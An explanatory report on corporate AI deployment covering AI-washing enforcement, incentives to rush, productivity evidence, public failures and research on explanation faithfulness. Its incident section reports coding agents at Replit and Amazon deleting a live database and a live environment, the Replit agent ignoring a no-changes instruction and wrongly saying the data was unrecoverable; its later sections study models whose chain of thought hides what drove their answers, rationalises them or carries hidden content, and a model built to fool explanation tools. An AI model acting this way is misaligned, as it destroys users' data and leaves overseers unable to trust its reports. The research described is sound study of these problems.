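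In one case, Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for his shopping app, Nate, by saying that its AI could complete purchases without human help. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Saniger allegedly restricted access to the dashboard that tracked automation and prioritised investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. He has pleaded not guilty. As of June 2026, his was the first such case heading for trial instead of a settlement, so no court had yet tested how far the SEC's approach extends.

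The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, began a sweep called Operation AI Comply in September 2024 with five actions. According to Everything-PR, the FTC expects firms to have reliable evidence for claims about AI before making them. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts a May 2026 action against three marketing companies over an "Active Listening" tool as the FTC's thirteenth AI-washing case since 2024. Seven of the last eight involved claims made to other businesses. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, counts more than a dozen cases in 2025 alone. The two counts conflict unless they define such cases differently.

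It is hard to say how much this deters anyone. The FTC's settlement with Air AI included an $18 million judgment, but the operators had to pay only $50,000 because they couldn't afford more, according to AI Law Wiki. The government has also sent mixed signals. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation, according to Mondaq. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against the AI writing service Rytr, but it later resolved other cases. The threat of prison probably deters individuals more than the fines do.

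These rules do little to slow a firm that is deploying AI. Fleischaker advises companies to distinguish plans from current capabilities, because claims about current capabilities need current evidence. "We are becoming AI-first" is mostly a plan, so it is hard to prove false. An executive who has told investors that AI already runs the company's customer service, when it does not, can either correct the claim or rush to make it true.

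### Rushing because a rival might

Fear of rivals can make a firm hurry even when it would prefer that everyone waited. In Dataiku's survey, 56% of chief executives said their competitors had a stronger AI strategy. The following example, with invented numbers in millions of pounds, shows how this fear works and why it matters who pays for the harm.

Two firms each choose whether to rush an AI system into use or wait until they have tested it properly. If both wait, each earns 6. If both rush, each earns 4, because they spend heavily and neither gets ahead. A firm that rushes alone earns 9 by taking customers from its rival, which earns 2. Rushing also causes an expected harm of 5, such as wrongful refusals or leaked data. The firm that rushed bears a share *s* of that harm, and other people bear the rest. The firm's earnings after paying its share are:

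| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm waits** | 6 | 2 |
| **Firm rushes** | 9 − 5*s* | 4 − 5*s* |

If the rival waits, rushing is better when 9 − 5*s* is more than 6, which means *s* is below 0.6. If the rival rushes, rushing is better when 4 − 5*s* is more than 2, which means *s* is below 0.4.

When *s* is below 0.4, the firm should rush whatever its rival does. Suppose *s* is 0.2, so a firm that rushes pays for 1 of the 5 units of harm it causes and other people bear the other 4. It earns 8 instead of 6 if the rival waits, and 3 instead of 2 if the rival rushes. The rival reasons in the same way, so both rush. Each earns 3 when they could have had 6, and other people bear 8 units of harm in total. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The two chief executives could agree that waiting would be better for both firms and still rush, since each would gain by rushing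 if the other waited.

When *s* is above 0.6, the firm earns more by waiting, whatever its rival does. At *s* = 0.8, it would pay 4 for the harm, so rushing would earn it either 5 instead of 6 or 0 instead of 2, depending on the rival's choice.

When *s* is between 0.4 and 0.6, each firm wants to do the opposite of the other. At 0.5, a firm whose rival waits earns 6.5 by rushing and 6 by waiting, while a firm whose rival rushes earns 1.5 by rushing and 2 by waiting. In the stable outcomes, one firm rushes and the other waits. If neither knows what the other will do, each may choose at random, and at 0.5 the equilibrium is for each to rush half the time. A firm can do well by committing first, because if it announces that it is going AI-first and its rival believes it, the rival's best reply is to wait. Many technology companies made similar announcements within months of each other, which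 looks more like the case where *s* is low, though some may have been following fashion.

No one has measured *s* for a real firm. It depends on how much of the harm people notice, how much of that they can trace to the firm, and how much of that the firm has to pay for. If people notice half of the harm and trace half of that to the firm, which pays for it in full, *s* is 0.25. Opaque models reduce *s* by making harm harder to trace. If the bank wrongly refuses the van owner, she may lose a season's work, while the bank loses the interest on £12,000 and probably never finds out. Liability law and insurance also change the share a firm bears. Executives don't seem to think *s* is zero. In Dataiku's survey, 79% were concerned about legal exposure from AI agents, and 57% said that being unable to explain a decision could cause a crisis of trust in their company or brand.

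*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a similar race in which the harm is lost customers. Laid-off workers have less to spend. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost spending, which is spread across all *N* firms in the industry. If each automated task saves the firm *v* and costs the industry ℓ in lost spending, and *k* is how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, then each firm automates a fraction (*v* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while (*v* − ℓ)/*k* would maximise the firms' combined profits. The two fractions are equal when there is only one firm, and the gap between them grows as competitors enter.

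In one illustration by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income in the industry. With very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best for them collectively. Competition, which people often expect to discipline firms, can therefore make excess automation worse. The result reverses if displaced workers find better-paid jobs, because each firm captures only a fraction of the extra spending and so automates too slowly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this less likely, because in past episodes displaced workers suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Their model leaves out mistakes by the AI itself, so it doesn't help to judge whether a particular loan decision was sound.

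### When waiting pays, and when it doesn't

Waiting can be valuable because a firm may learn something before it commits. Economists call this the option value of delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system has a 60% chance of working and earning the firm 10, and a 40% chance of failing and costing it 8 in compensation and lost customers. Deploying now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8, or 2.8 on average. If the firm waits a year, it learns from other firms whether the system works and deploys only if it does. It then earns 8 instead of 10 because it has lost a year, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 8, or 4.8 on average.

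The advantage of waiting depends on the failure being expensive to undo. If the firm could switch the system off and put things right for a cost of 1, deploying now would be worth 5.6, and it should do so. Firms therefore have good reason to move quickly on an internal search tool and slowly on loan refusals. Waiting would also stop being worthwhile if rivals would take so much business during the year that the firm could later earn less than about 4.7. And firms can't all wait for others to go first, because then nobody would learn anything.

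Some executives seem to see the value of delay. In Dataiku's survey of chief executives, 65% worried more about over-investing in AI than under-investing, and 51% had delayed AI projects because of uncertainty about regulation. In its poll of chief information officers, 74% regretted at least one major AI purchase from the previous 18 months, and 85% said that gaps in tracing or explaining what AI did had delayed projects or stopped them from going into use.

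The best argument for deploying AI quickly is that people make bad decisions too. Suppose a bank's officers wrongly refuse 12 in every 100 applicants who would have repaid, and a model would wrongly refuse 8. If the bank has 10,000 such applicants a year, each year of delay unfairly denies loans to 400 more people. Quick deployment would then do people outside the bank more good than harm, and a bank that gained little from preventing wrongful refusals might move too slowly. People who ask only whether a model is safe enough tend to miss this because credit officers' error rates aren't announced.

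But a bank can make that argument only if it knows both error rates. It may never have measured its officers' mistakes, and the applicants they refused left no repayment record to check. The bank could run the model alongside the officers for a few months without acting on the model's scores. It could also lend to a small random sample of the applicants whom either would refuse, to see who repays. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, and it would not know the full error rates until the borrowers had had time to default.

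## Has rapid deployment paid off, and what has gone wrong?

Most firms have not yet seen much effect from AI in their own results. The broadest evidence is *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% of executives said it had made no difference to their firm's productivity over the previous three years, and more than 90% said the same of employment.

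### What firms report

The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a rise of more than 5% to a fall of more than 5%. To calculate an average, Yotzov and colleagues counted each large change as 7.5% and each small one as 2.5%. They estimated that AI had raised productivity, measured as sales per employee, by an average of 0.29% over three years, and that its average effect on employment was close to zero.

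The same executives expected much more from the next three years. A quarter predicted a small rise in productivity and 12% a large one. Counting a small rise as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5% gives an average of 0.25 × 2.5 + 0.12 × 7.5, or about 1.5%, which the few who predicted a fall bring down to 1.4%. More than half of that comes from the 12% who predicted a large rise, so the estimate depends heavily on whether 7.5% is a fair guess at what they meant.

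These respondents are reliable. Most are chief executives or finance chiefs, none are paid to answer, and the panels' past forecasts of sales and hiring have been accurate. But estimating how much of last year's sales came from AI is harder than forecasting sales, and an executive may well report a very small gain as none. The 89% also includes firms that don't use AI. If every firm that noticed a change uses AI, about 16% of firms that use AI noticed one.

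The effect may be growing. *Half a per cent in three years* (Heaton, 2026) cites the Bank of England's November 2026 report, in which UK firms said AI had raised productivity by around 0.5% over three years. The UK figure in the earlier survey was no higher than 0.29%. Heaton compares the 0.5% gain to a team that used to handle 200 jobs a month and now handles 201.

US official statistics show much lower use, partly because the Census Bureau asks only about the previous two weeks. The share of businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calculates that it was about 40% among firms with at least 250 employees. Comparisons with figures from before November 2025 are unreliable, because the Bureau then stopped asking about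 AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about any business function. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) reports that 95.7% of answers about jobs in the winter of 2025–26 were "no change", with the rest split almost evenly between more staff and fewer.

Studies that use company accounts have more mixed results. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 recent papers on AI in firms. One, on EU and US firms from 2019 to 2024, found that adopting AI raised labour productivity by about 4%, mostly at large firms, and attributed the gain to firms investing in more capital per worker. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the heaviest AI users among large US companies did not consistently have higher revenue per employee. The paper notes that firms with less productive staff may be keener to use AI, which would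 hide a real benefit.

Two other findings in Castellacci's review are relevant to AI-first strategies. In French data from 2018, firms that built their own AI still had higher productivity after researchers accounted for better firms being more likely to adopt it, while firms that bought AI did not. A firm that rents the same model as everyone else resembles the buyers. In a survey of US finance chiefs, the productivity gains came through innovation and demand, as firms found more or better things to sell. By contrast, Fiverr and Block mostly promised investors smaller teams.

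Mark Ma's research, published in Fortune, found no measurable link between productivity and managers' optimism about AI.

All of this evidence lags the technology. A late-2025 survey about the previous three years mostly covers chatbots, while many firms now use agents that can work for hours. In an August 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents at large organisations said they were scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*), who completed most of their analysis at the Federal Reserve in June 2026, still judged AI's effect on national productivity growth to be small. They thought the recent pickup in productivity growth probably had causes that predate generative AI.

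### Why faster work may not improve results

Researchers have found large gains from AI in writing, programming and customer support. A worked example with invented numbers shows how a company's accounts can reflect only part of such a gain.

Suppose a bank's staff spend ten hours on a loan application, including two hours writing a credit report. AI cuts the writing to 30 minutes, saving 90 minutes. An officer then spends 30 minutes checking the draft. In one case in ten, the officer finds a serious error and spends two hours redoing the report, which adds an average of 12 minutes per application. The bank therefore saves 48 minutes out of 600, or 8%, even though the supplier can accurately advertise that AI makes writing the report four times faster. Skipping the check saves more time, but the bank or its customers then bear the consequences of the errors.

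Even the 8% may not show up in output per employee, which stays the same if the bank employs the same officers and receives the same number of applications. The officers may do more careful work or have a less hectic day, which has some value, but sales per employee doesn't measure that. McKinsey's respondents seem to have this problem, since Tinkoff and colleagues describe organisations as still trying to capture the benefits that workers get from using AI individually.

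People also use AI for only a small part of the week. The executives in *Firm Data on AI* averaged 1.5 hours. If AI doubled their output during that time, they would gain the equivalent of 1.5 hours of work, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

Bigger gains usually require a firm to change something besides the tool. Castellacci describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG connected an assistant sold by the software company SAP to its own records of past software migrations, including 200,000 pages of documentation. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about 90 minutes a day. Much of the work was deciding which of three million documents to give the assistant. Rivals can buy the same assistant, but they don't have KPMG's records. When rivals can buy everything behind a gain, Castellacci notes, the AI tool gives none of them an advantage, and competition may lead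 them to pass the savings on to customers.

That kind of work costs money long before it earns any. Economists call the resulting pattern a J-curve, because performance dips and then rises above where it began. Castellacci's review includes a study of US factories and other establishments between 2017 and 2021 that found this pattern, with short-run losses at older establishments before longer-run gains. The finding supports patience with a disappointing first year, but executives can also use it to excuse a failing project, because an early dip looks the same whether or not a gain will follow. A board can tell the difference sooner if it writes down in advance what should improve and by when.

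### Did 95% of AI pilots fail?

In July 2025 Project NANDA, a group at the MIT Media Lab, published *The GenAI Divide*. According to Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), it concluded that 95% of organisations were getting no return on $30–40 billion of spending on generative AI. Investors took the report as an indictment of AI as a whole, though that wasn't quite what the research found, according to Fortune's *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (2025).

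The report uses the figure for three different things. It gives 95% as the share of organisations with zero return, and 5% as both the share of "integrated" pilots earning millions and the share of custom AI tools that reach production. There is no reason for these percentages to match, because an organisation can run ten pilots and profit from one, and a tool can reach production and lose money.

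Futuriom's *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025) traces the number to a chart on task-specific tools. About 60% of organisations had investigated one, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had put one into production. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and most of the other 95% never ran one. For general-purpose chatbots, the same chart shows that 50% ran pilots and 40% reached implementation, a success rate of four in five.

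The report also found that projects with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time and internal ones 33%, according to BigDATAwire. Those rates are hard to reconcile with a 5% success rate, since any average of them would be at least 33%, so the report must have used different samples or definitions of success for the two findings.

Project NANDA's report describes 52 interviews and about 150 survey responses collected at four conferences. OODA Loop's *95% of generative AI pilots at companies are failing* instead gives 150 interviews and 350 survey responses. BigDATAwire adds that the project counted pilots as failures if they didn't produce sustained profit gains, even if they helped in other ways. Project NANDA also develops infrastructure for AI agents, so it had an interest in finding existing tools inadequate. Futuriom quotes a critic, Werbach, who called on the project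 to release its full data or retract the report.

It is still plausible that most early projects earned little, and the executive survey also suggests this, but the 95% figure isn't a failure rate for pilots.

### How failures become public

The best-known failures are unrepresentative, because failures tend to reach the news when they involve an outside witness, a famous company or an embarrassing detail. A wrongly refused loan is less visible than a crashed website or a missing database. Published successes are also selective, since firms choose to report them. The following cases show how particular controls failed and who answered for it, but not how often such failures happen.

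### Klarna's customer service

In a February 2024 press release, the Swedish payments company Klarna said its new customer service assistant, built on OpenAI's models, had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna also said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that the average time to resolve a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two. It expected the assistant to increase profit by $40 million that year.

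Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost and ended up with lower quality. Klarna began recruiting for flexible remote customer service work, and Siemiatkowski promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

The assistant still handled most conversations after this change, though news reports often present it as Klarna abandoning AI. By late 2025 Klarna estimated that the assistant did the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. The company changed how customers could reach a person. Unusually, Siemiatkowski both championed the policy and took responsibility for its results. He blamed how Klarna had set its priorities, not the model or its supplier. The harm fell on customers, who received poorer service, and on the agents whose work Klarna no longer needed, many of whom were employed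 by outside contractors.

The early figures may all have been accurate. Average resolution time can fall sharply while a minority of customers with complicated problems get worse help, and a customer who gives up may look the same in the data as one whose problem is solved.

Another company's success with AI in customer support was better measured. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 support agents at a software firm that introduced an AI assistant in stages, so they could compare agents who had it with agents who didn't yet. The assistant suggested replies, and the agents decided whether to use them. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the most experienced got slightly faster but did slightly worse work. The study doesn't show that keeping a person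 responsible for every reply caused the gain, and Klarna's approach saved more on wages.

### Deloitte's invented references

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that automatically penalised people on welfare for missing their obligations. The department published the report in July 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

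The department published a corrected version in October. The new text disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a generative AI model, through a service the department licensed and hosted. Deloitte agreed to repay only the final instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations hadn't changed.

Deloitte took the public blame as a firm and confirmed that some references were wrong, but didn't say that AI had produced them. This makes little difference to accountability, because a firm that puts its name to a report is responsible for the footnotes whether a model or an employee wrote them. Anyone could have caught these errors by looking up the sources, but neither Deloitte's reviewers nor the department did so before publication. The visible new control was the disclosure, which warns readers to be careful but doesn't verify the references.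 The claim that the recommendations still stood is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a client buys such a review partly for the evidence behind it.

### Coding agents at Replit and Amazon

Replit sells a service in which an AI agent builds software from instructions in plain English. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was trying it out in public. On the ninth day the agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes without permission. The agent then generated a message saying that the data could not be recovered, but Lemkin restored it anyway.

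Lemkin had approved the project, but his instruction to stop was only text for the model to consider. Nothing in the system enforced it, because Replit let the agent write to an app's live database while still developing the app. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code. The separation is the stronger remedy, since it protects live data even if the model ignores an instruction and nobody knows why.

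Amazon gave a very different account of its own incident. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, its coding agent, change a live system in December 2025. Kiro deleted and recreated the environment it was working on, and a 13-hour interruption followed. The newspaper said the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, as they normally would.

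Amazon responded publicly that the cause was "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region, and that no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It nonetheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

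Amazon is right that giving the agent too much access was a human mistake. But it doesn't explain why the agent chose such a drastic fix, when an engineer with the same permissions might have hesitated. Its explanation also covers only the engineer's decision, not those of the managers who set a target for weekly AI use or of whoever allowed agents to work on live systems before peer review was compulsory.

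A larger failure in March 2026 left many shoppers unable to see prices or check out on Amazon's website for several hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing note on a series of outages had listed AI-assisted changes among the contributing factors. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents under review had involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. It said that in that one incident an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. By that account, the engineer, the tool, and whoever should have updated the wiki were each partly at fault.

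## How far can anyone explain why a model decided as it did?

Amazon didn't explain why its coding agent deleted the environment it was working on. How far a firm could explain such a decision depends on what the person asking wants to know, because "explanation" can mean an answer to any of three questions.

The bank's board may want to know which facts its credit model uses in general and how much each tends to matter. The van owner wants to know why it gave her a score of 540. The regulator wants to know whether refusing her was justified, which depends on whether applicants like her really default more often and whether the bank may fairly use the facts that set them apart. Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. For example, if the bank could prove that her postcode lowered her score by 60 points, it would have explained the refusal without justifying it.

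### Sharing out the blame for a score

The most popular explanation tools use feature attribution, which divides a model's output among the facts that went into it. Suppose a very simple model estimates the risk that a borrower will default from two facts:

| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal income** | 10% | 22% |
| **Low income** | 16% | 40% |

An applicant with a low income and missed payments has a risk of 40%, 30 points above the baseline of 10%. Her income's share of those points depends on which fact one adds first. Low income adds 6 points if it comes first (10% to 16%) but 18 if it comes after the missed payments (22% to 40%).

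In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved a similar problem, how to share the gains of a joint project among people who contribute different things. Shapley's answer was to average each person's contribution over every possible order of joining. For a model with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is what feature *i* adds to them. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before *i*. With two features there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

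- Low income: ½ × (16 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 22) = 12 points
- Missed payments: ½ × (22 − 10) + ½ × (40 − 16) = 18 points

The shares add up to the full 30 points, as Shapley values always do. That makes them attractive for a refusal letter, but they don't show how many points come from the two facts in combination. Low income alone adds 6 points and missed payments alone add 12. The remaining 12 points arise only when both are present, and the formula splits them equally between the two facts.

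A different model could produce the same split with no interaction if it put the risk at 22% for low income alone, 28% for missed payments alone and 40% for both. Suppose the bank lends only to applicants whose risk is below 20%. If an applicant with both problems clears her missed payments, her risk drops to 16% under the original model and she gets the loan. Under the other model, it drops to 22% and she is refused. Her explanation beforehand would have been the same under either model, with 12 points for income and 18 for missed payments.

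Most real models can't run with a feature missing, so a tool such as SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, fills the gap with values from other applicants. Its estimates depend on which applicants it uses. With 30 features there are more than a billion sets of features to try, so the tool normally has to sample them.

### What would have changed the answer

A counterfactual explanation avoids the problem of dividing points. It tells the applicant what change would have reversed the decision, for example, "You would have been accepted if you had missed no payments." The bank finds such a change by altering her application and rerunning the model until the result changes. Nobody needs to understand how the model works internally, and the method would correctly distinguish the two models above.

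A counterfactual explanation is probably more useful to the van owner, who wanted to know what she could change. But there are usually several true counterfactuals, and the bank chooses which to send. Some are useless to her, such as one that requires her to be ten years older. Others change one fact but ignore what would change with it. If she took a better-paid job, for example, she would have spent less time with her employer, which might lower her score. The bank might also retrain the model before she reapplies.

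Counterfactuals don't establish that a decision was justified, although they can help to show that it wasn't. For example, "You would have been accepted if you had a different surname" is a good explanation of a rejection, but a surname is a very bad reason to reject someone.

### Tools that disagree, and tools that people can fool

Two attribution tools may give a bank different reasons for the same loan refusal. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such tools at work, and 21 had often run into this problem. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

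Krishna and colleagues then compared six popular explanation methods on four datasets. One test used a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of those facts ran in opposite directions for several defendants. Disagreement tended to be worse when models used more facts, and at least as bad for neural networks as for simpler models. Two of the methods, however, agreed closely on images.

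Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. In the worked example, the effect of low income is 6, 12 or 18 points, depending on whether one takes its effect alone, its Shapley value, or how much the risk would fall without it. All three figures are correct, so a firm can pick whichever suits it, and few practitioners seem to have a principled way to choose. People shown conflicting explanations by Krishna and colleagues described an arbitrary rule, such as going with a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do in 86% of responses. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the tools agree more, but two tools can agree and both be misleading.

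A firm could also design a model to mislead the tools used to explain it. LIME and SHAP, two of the most widely used, feed a model many altered versions of a real record and measure how the output changes. Many of those altered records look unlike any real person. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this by building a model that detected which records were real, applied a discriminatory rule to those, and applied a harmless rule to the artificial ones. In a test on criminal justice data, the hidden rule depended only on race, yet LIME mostly attributed the model's decisions to an irrelevant feature. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool. A regulator who saw only the explanations would have had little reason to object, but could have caught the discrimination by testing the model on real cases.

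### Why written reasoning can leave out the real cause

Language models seem to offer a way around this problem, since anyone can ask one for its reasons. Many also generate a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. A manager who reads it may well feel that the model is no longer opaque.

Researchers distinguish plausible explanations, which sound right to people, from faithful ones, which reflect what produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, argue that language models' explanations of themselves are highly plausible but of doubtful faithfulness. One reason is that a model generates its explanation by the same process as any other text, without a log of its own computations to draw on.

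Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a chain of thought can be unfaithful:

- **Rationalisation.** The model has in effect settled on an answer already, and the text supplies an argument for it.
- **Scaffolding.** Writing the text gives the model room for further computation, but the words don't describe that computation.
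- **Hidden content.** The choice or order of words carries information that a human reader can't see.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) describes a more mundane problem, where steps in some chains of thought look coherent but have no real causal link to the question or the answer.

Training may encourage models to rationalise their decisions. Developers have often trained language models with a separate "reward model" that scores whole responses, and a confident argument can score better than an admission such as "I chose this because the professor did". When Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as the scorer in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), it strongly favoured responses that left out what had really influenced the answer. This evidence is indirect, because they had no access to the reward models that developers used.

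### Experiments with planted hints

An explanation is hard to check when nobody knows what caused the decision, so researchers introduce a cause themselves. Chua and Evans gave models ordinary multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with an added cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If a model switched to B, the cue had very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned its influence. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned it 59% of the time, compared with 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", the rate was close to zero for every model.

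Later in 2025, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Young extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and nearly 42,000 runs. Rates of acknowledgment ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's size did little to predict its rate.

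These percentages depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a different version of the model and a more lenient judge may explain the gap. Even on identical responses, two automated judging methods gave overall rates of 69.7% and 82.6%. A bank therefore can't learn much from a single "faithfulness score" advertised by a supplier.

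The models' reasoning acknowledged hints from a stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but acknowledged claims that the model had given the same answer before only 35.5% of the time. Hints that involved breaking rules were easier to spot in the text than social pressure. Social pressure is probably the more common kind in a bank. A note on the file such as "we usually decline these" could sway a model without appearing among its reasons.

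Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all that a customer sees. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning passages but only 28.6% of the answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but a keyword count can't show that, because the answers may have left out the hint simply because they were short. A bank that keeps only the final answers would nevertheless lose much of the available evidence. The reasoning can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion to Young's study, cites experiments in which models settled on an answer early but kept writing as if they were still working it out.

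Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, used pairs of plain factual questions that reversed the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked whether an Indian river was south of an Argentine salt flat, compared hemispheres and answered no. When the places were swapped, it argued that "south of" meant little for places on different continents, and again answered no. Each argument sounds reasonable on its own. By a strict definition, this happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also acknowledged only a quarter of planted hints, so a model can do very well on one test of faithfulness and badly on another.

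### Hidden factors in hiring and lending

The most relevant evidence for a bank comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven language models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. The researchers generated pairs of applications that differed in one respect, such as the applicant's gender or the formality of the writing. They flagged a factor if changing it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount but the models rarely gave it as a reason.

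Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In its reasoning, the model described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first application and the same ratio as outweighed by good credit in the second. Across 2,500 applications, it approved people from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped. At a bank with 10,000 applications a year, a shift of that size would change the outcome for about 370 people.

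Other flagged factors moved decisions by between 1.5 and 6 points, including some that few auditors would think to check. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved formally written applications 3.3 and 4.4 points more often than informal ones.

The demographic effects mostly favoured women and minorities, but the direction may partly reflect flaws in the artificial applications, since changing a name can change more than it seems to. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The main lesson for a reviewer is that someone who read only the rejected application would have seen a sensible paragraph about debt, whichever group the effect favoured.

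The same study tested whether a firm could deliberately hide a bias by instructing a model to favour certain applicants and keep this out of its reasoning. Paired tests still detected 85% of these biases. Nguyen and colleagues found that a firm's standing instructions can also change the style of a model's reasons, by bringing out or suppressing self-interested justifications the model picked up in training, so a bank's prompt can affect the explanation an auditor later reads.

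### How much these explanations are still worth

It would be wrong to conclude that models' explanations are worthless. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, started from the idea that a good explanation should help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. They showed other AI models a decision, for example on whether a patient had heart disease, and asked them to predict the original model's decision about a slightly different patient. The predictors tried this with and without the original model's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

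(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. Scores across 18 models ranged from 11% to 37%. Predictors also did better with a model's own explanations than with those from a different model that had made the same decision, which suggests that the explanations contain some self-knowledge. However, between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one scenario, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two groups of pedestrians and let four men die, citing a principle of not intervening, but it intervened when the researchers swapped the genders.

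This result is compatible with the hidden biases. An explanation that mentions income and debt will correctly predict most loan decisions, because these determine most of them. But it can still omit a factor that changes 4 decisions in 100. The explanation is good enough for many everyday purposes, but it is least reliable on the kind of factor a discrimination complaint would be about.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which readers found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. They recommend treating an explanation as an argument for a person to check, not as a record of what happened. That seems right, and an explanation used this way can help even if it doesn't reflect how the model decided. If the explanation for refusing a loan is a high debt ratio, a loan officer can look up the ratio and decide whether it justifies the refusal. The officer still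 won't know whether the model's decision depended on the ratio. In *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems*, Bagave, Westberg and colleagues (2025) also regard explainability as one tool for accountability, not a solution by itself.

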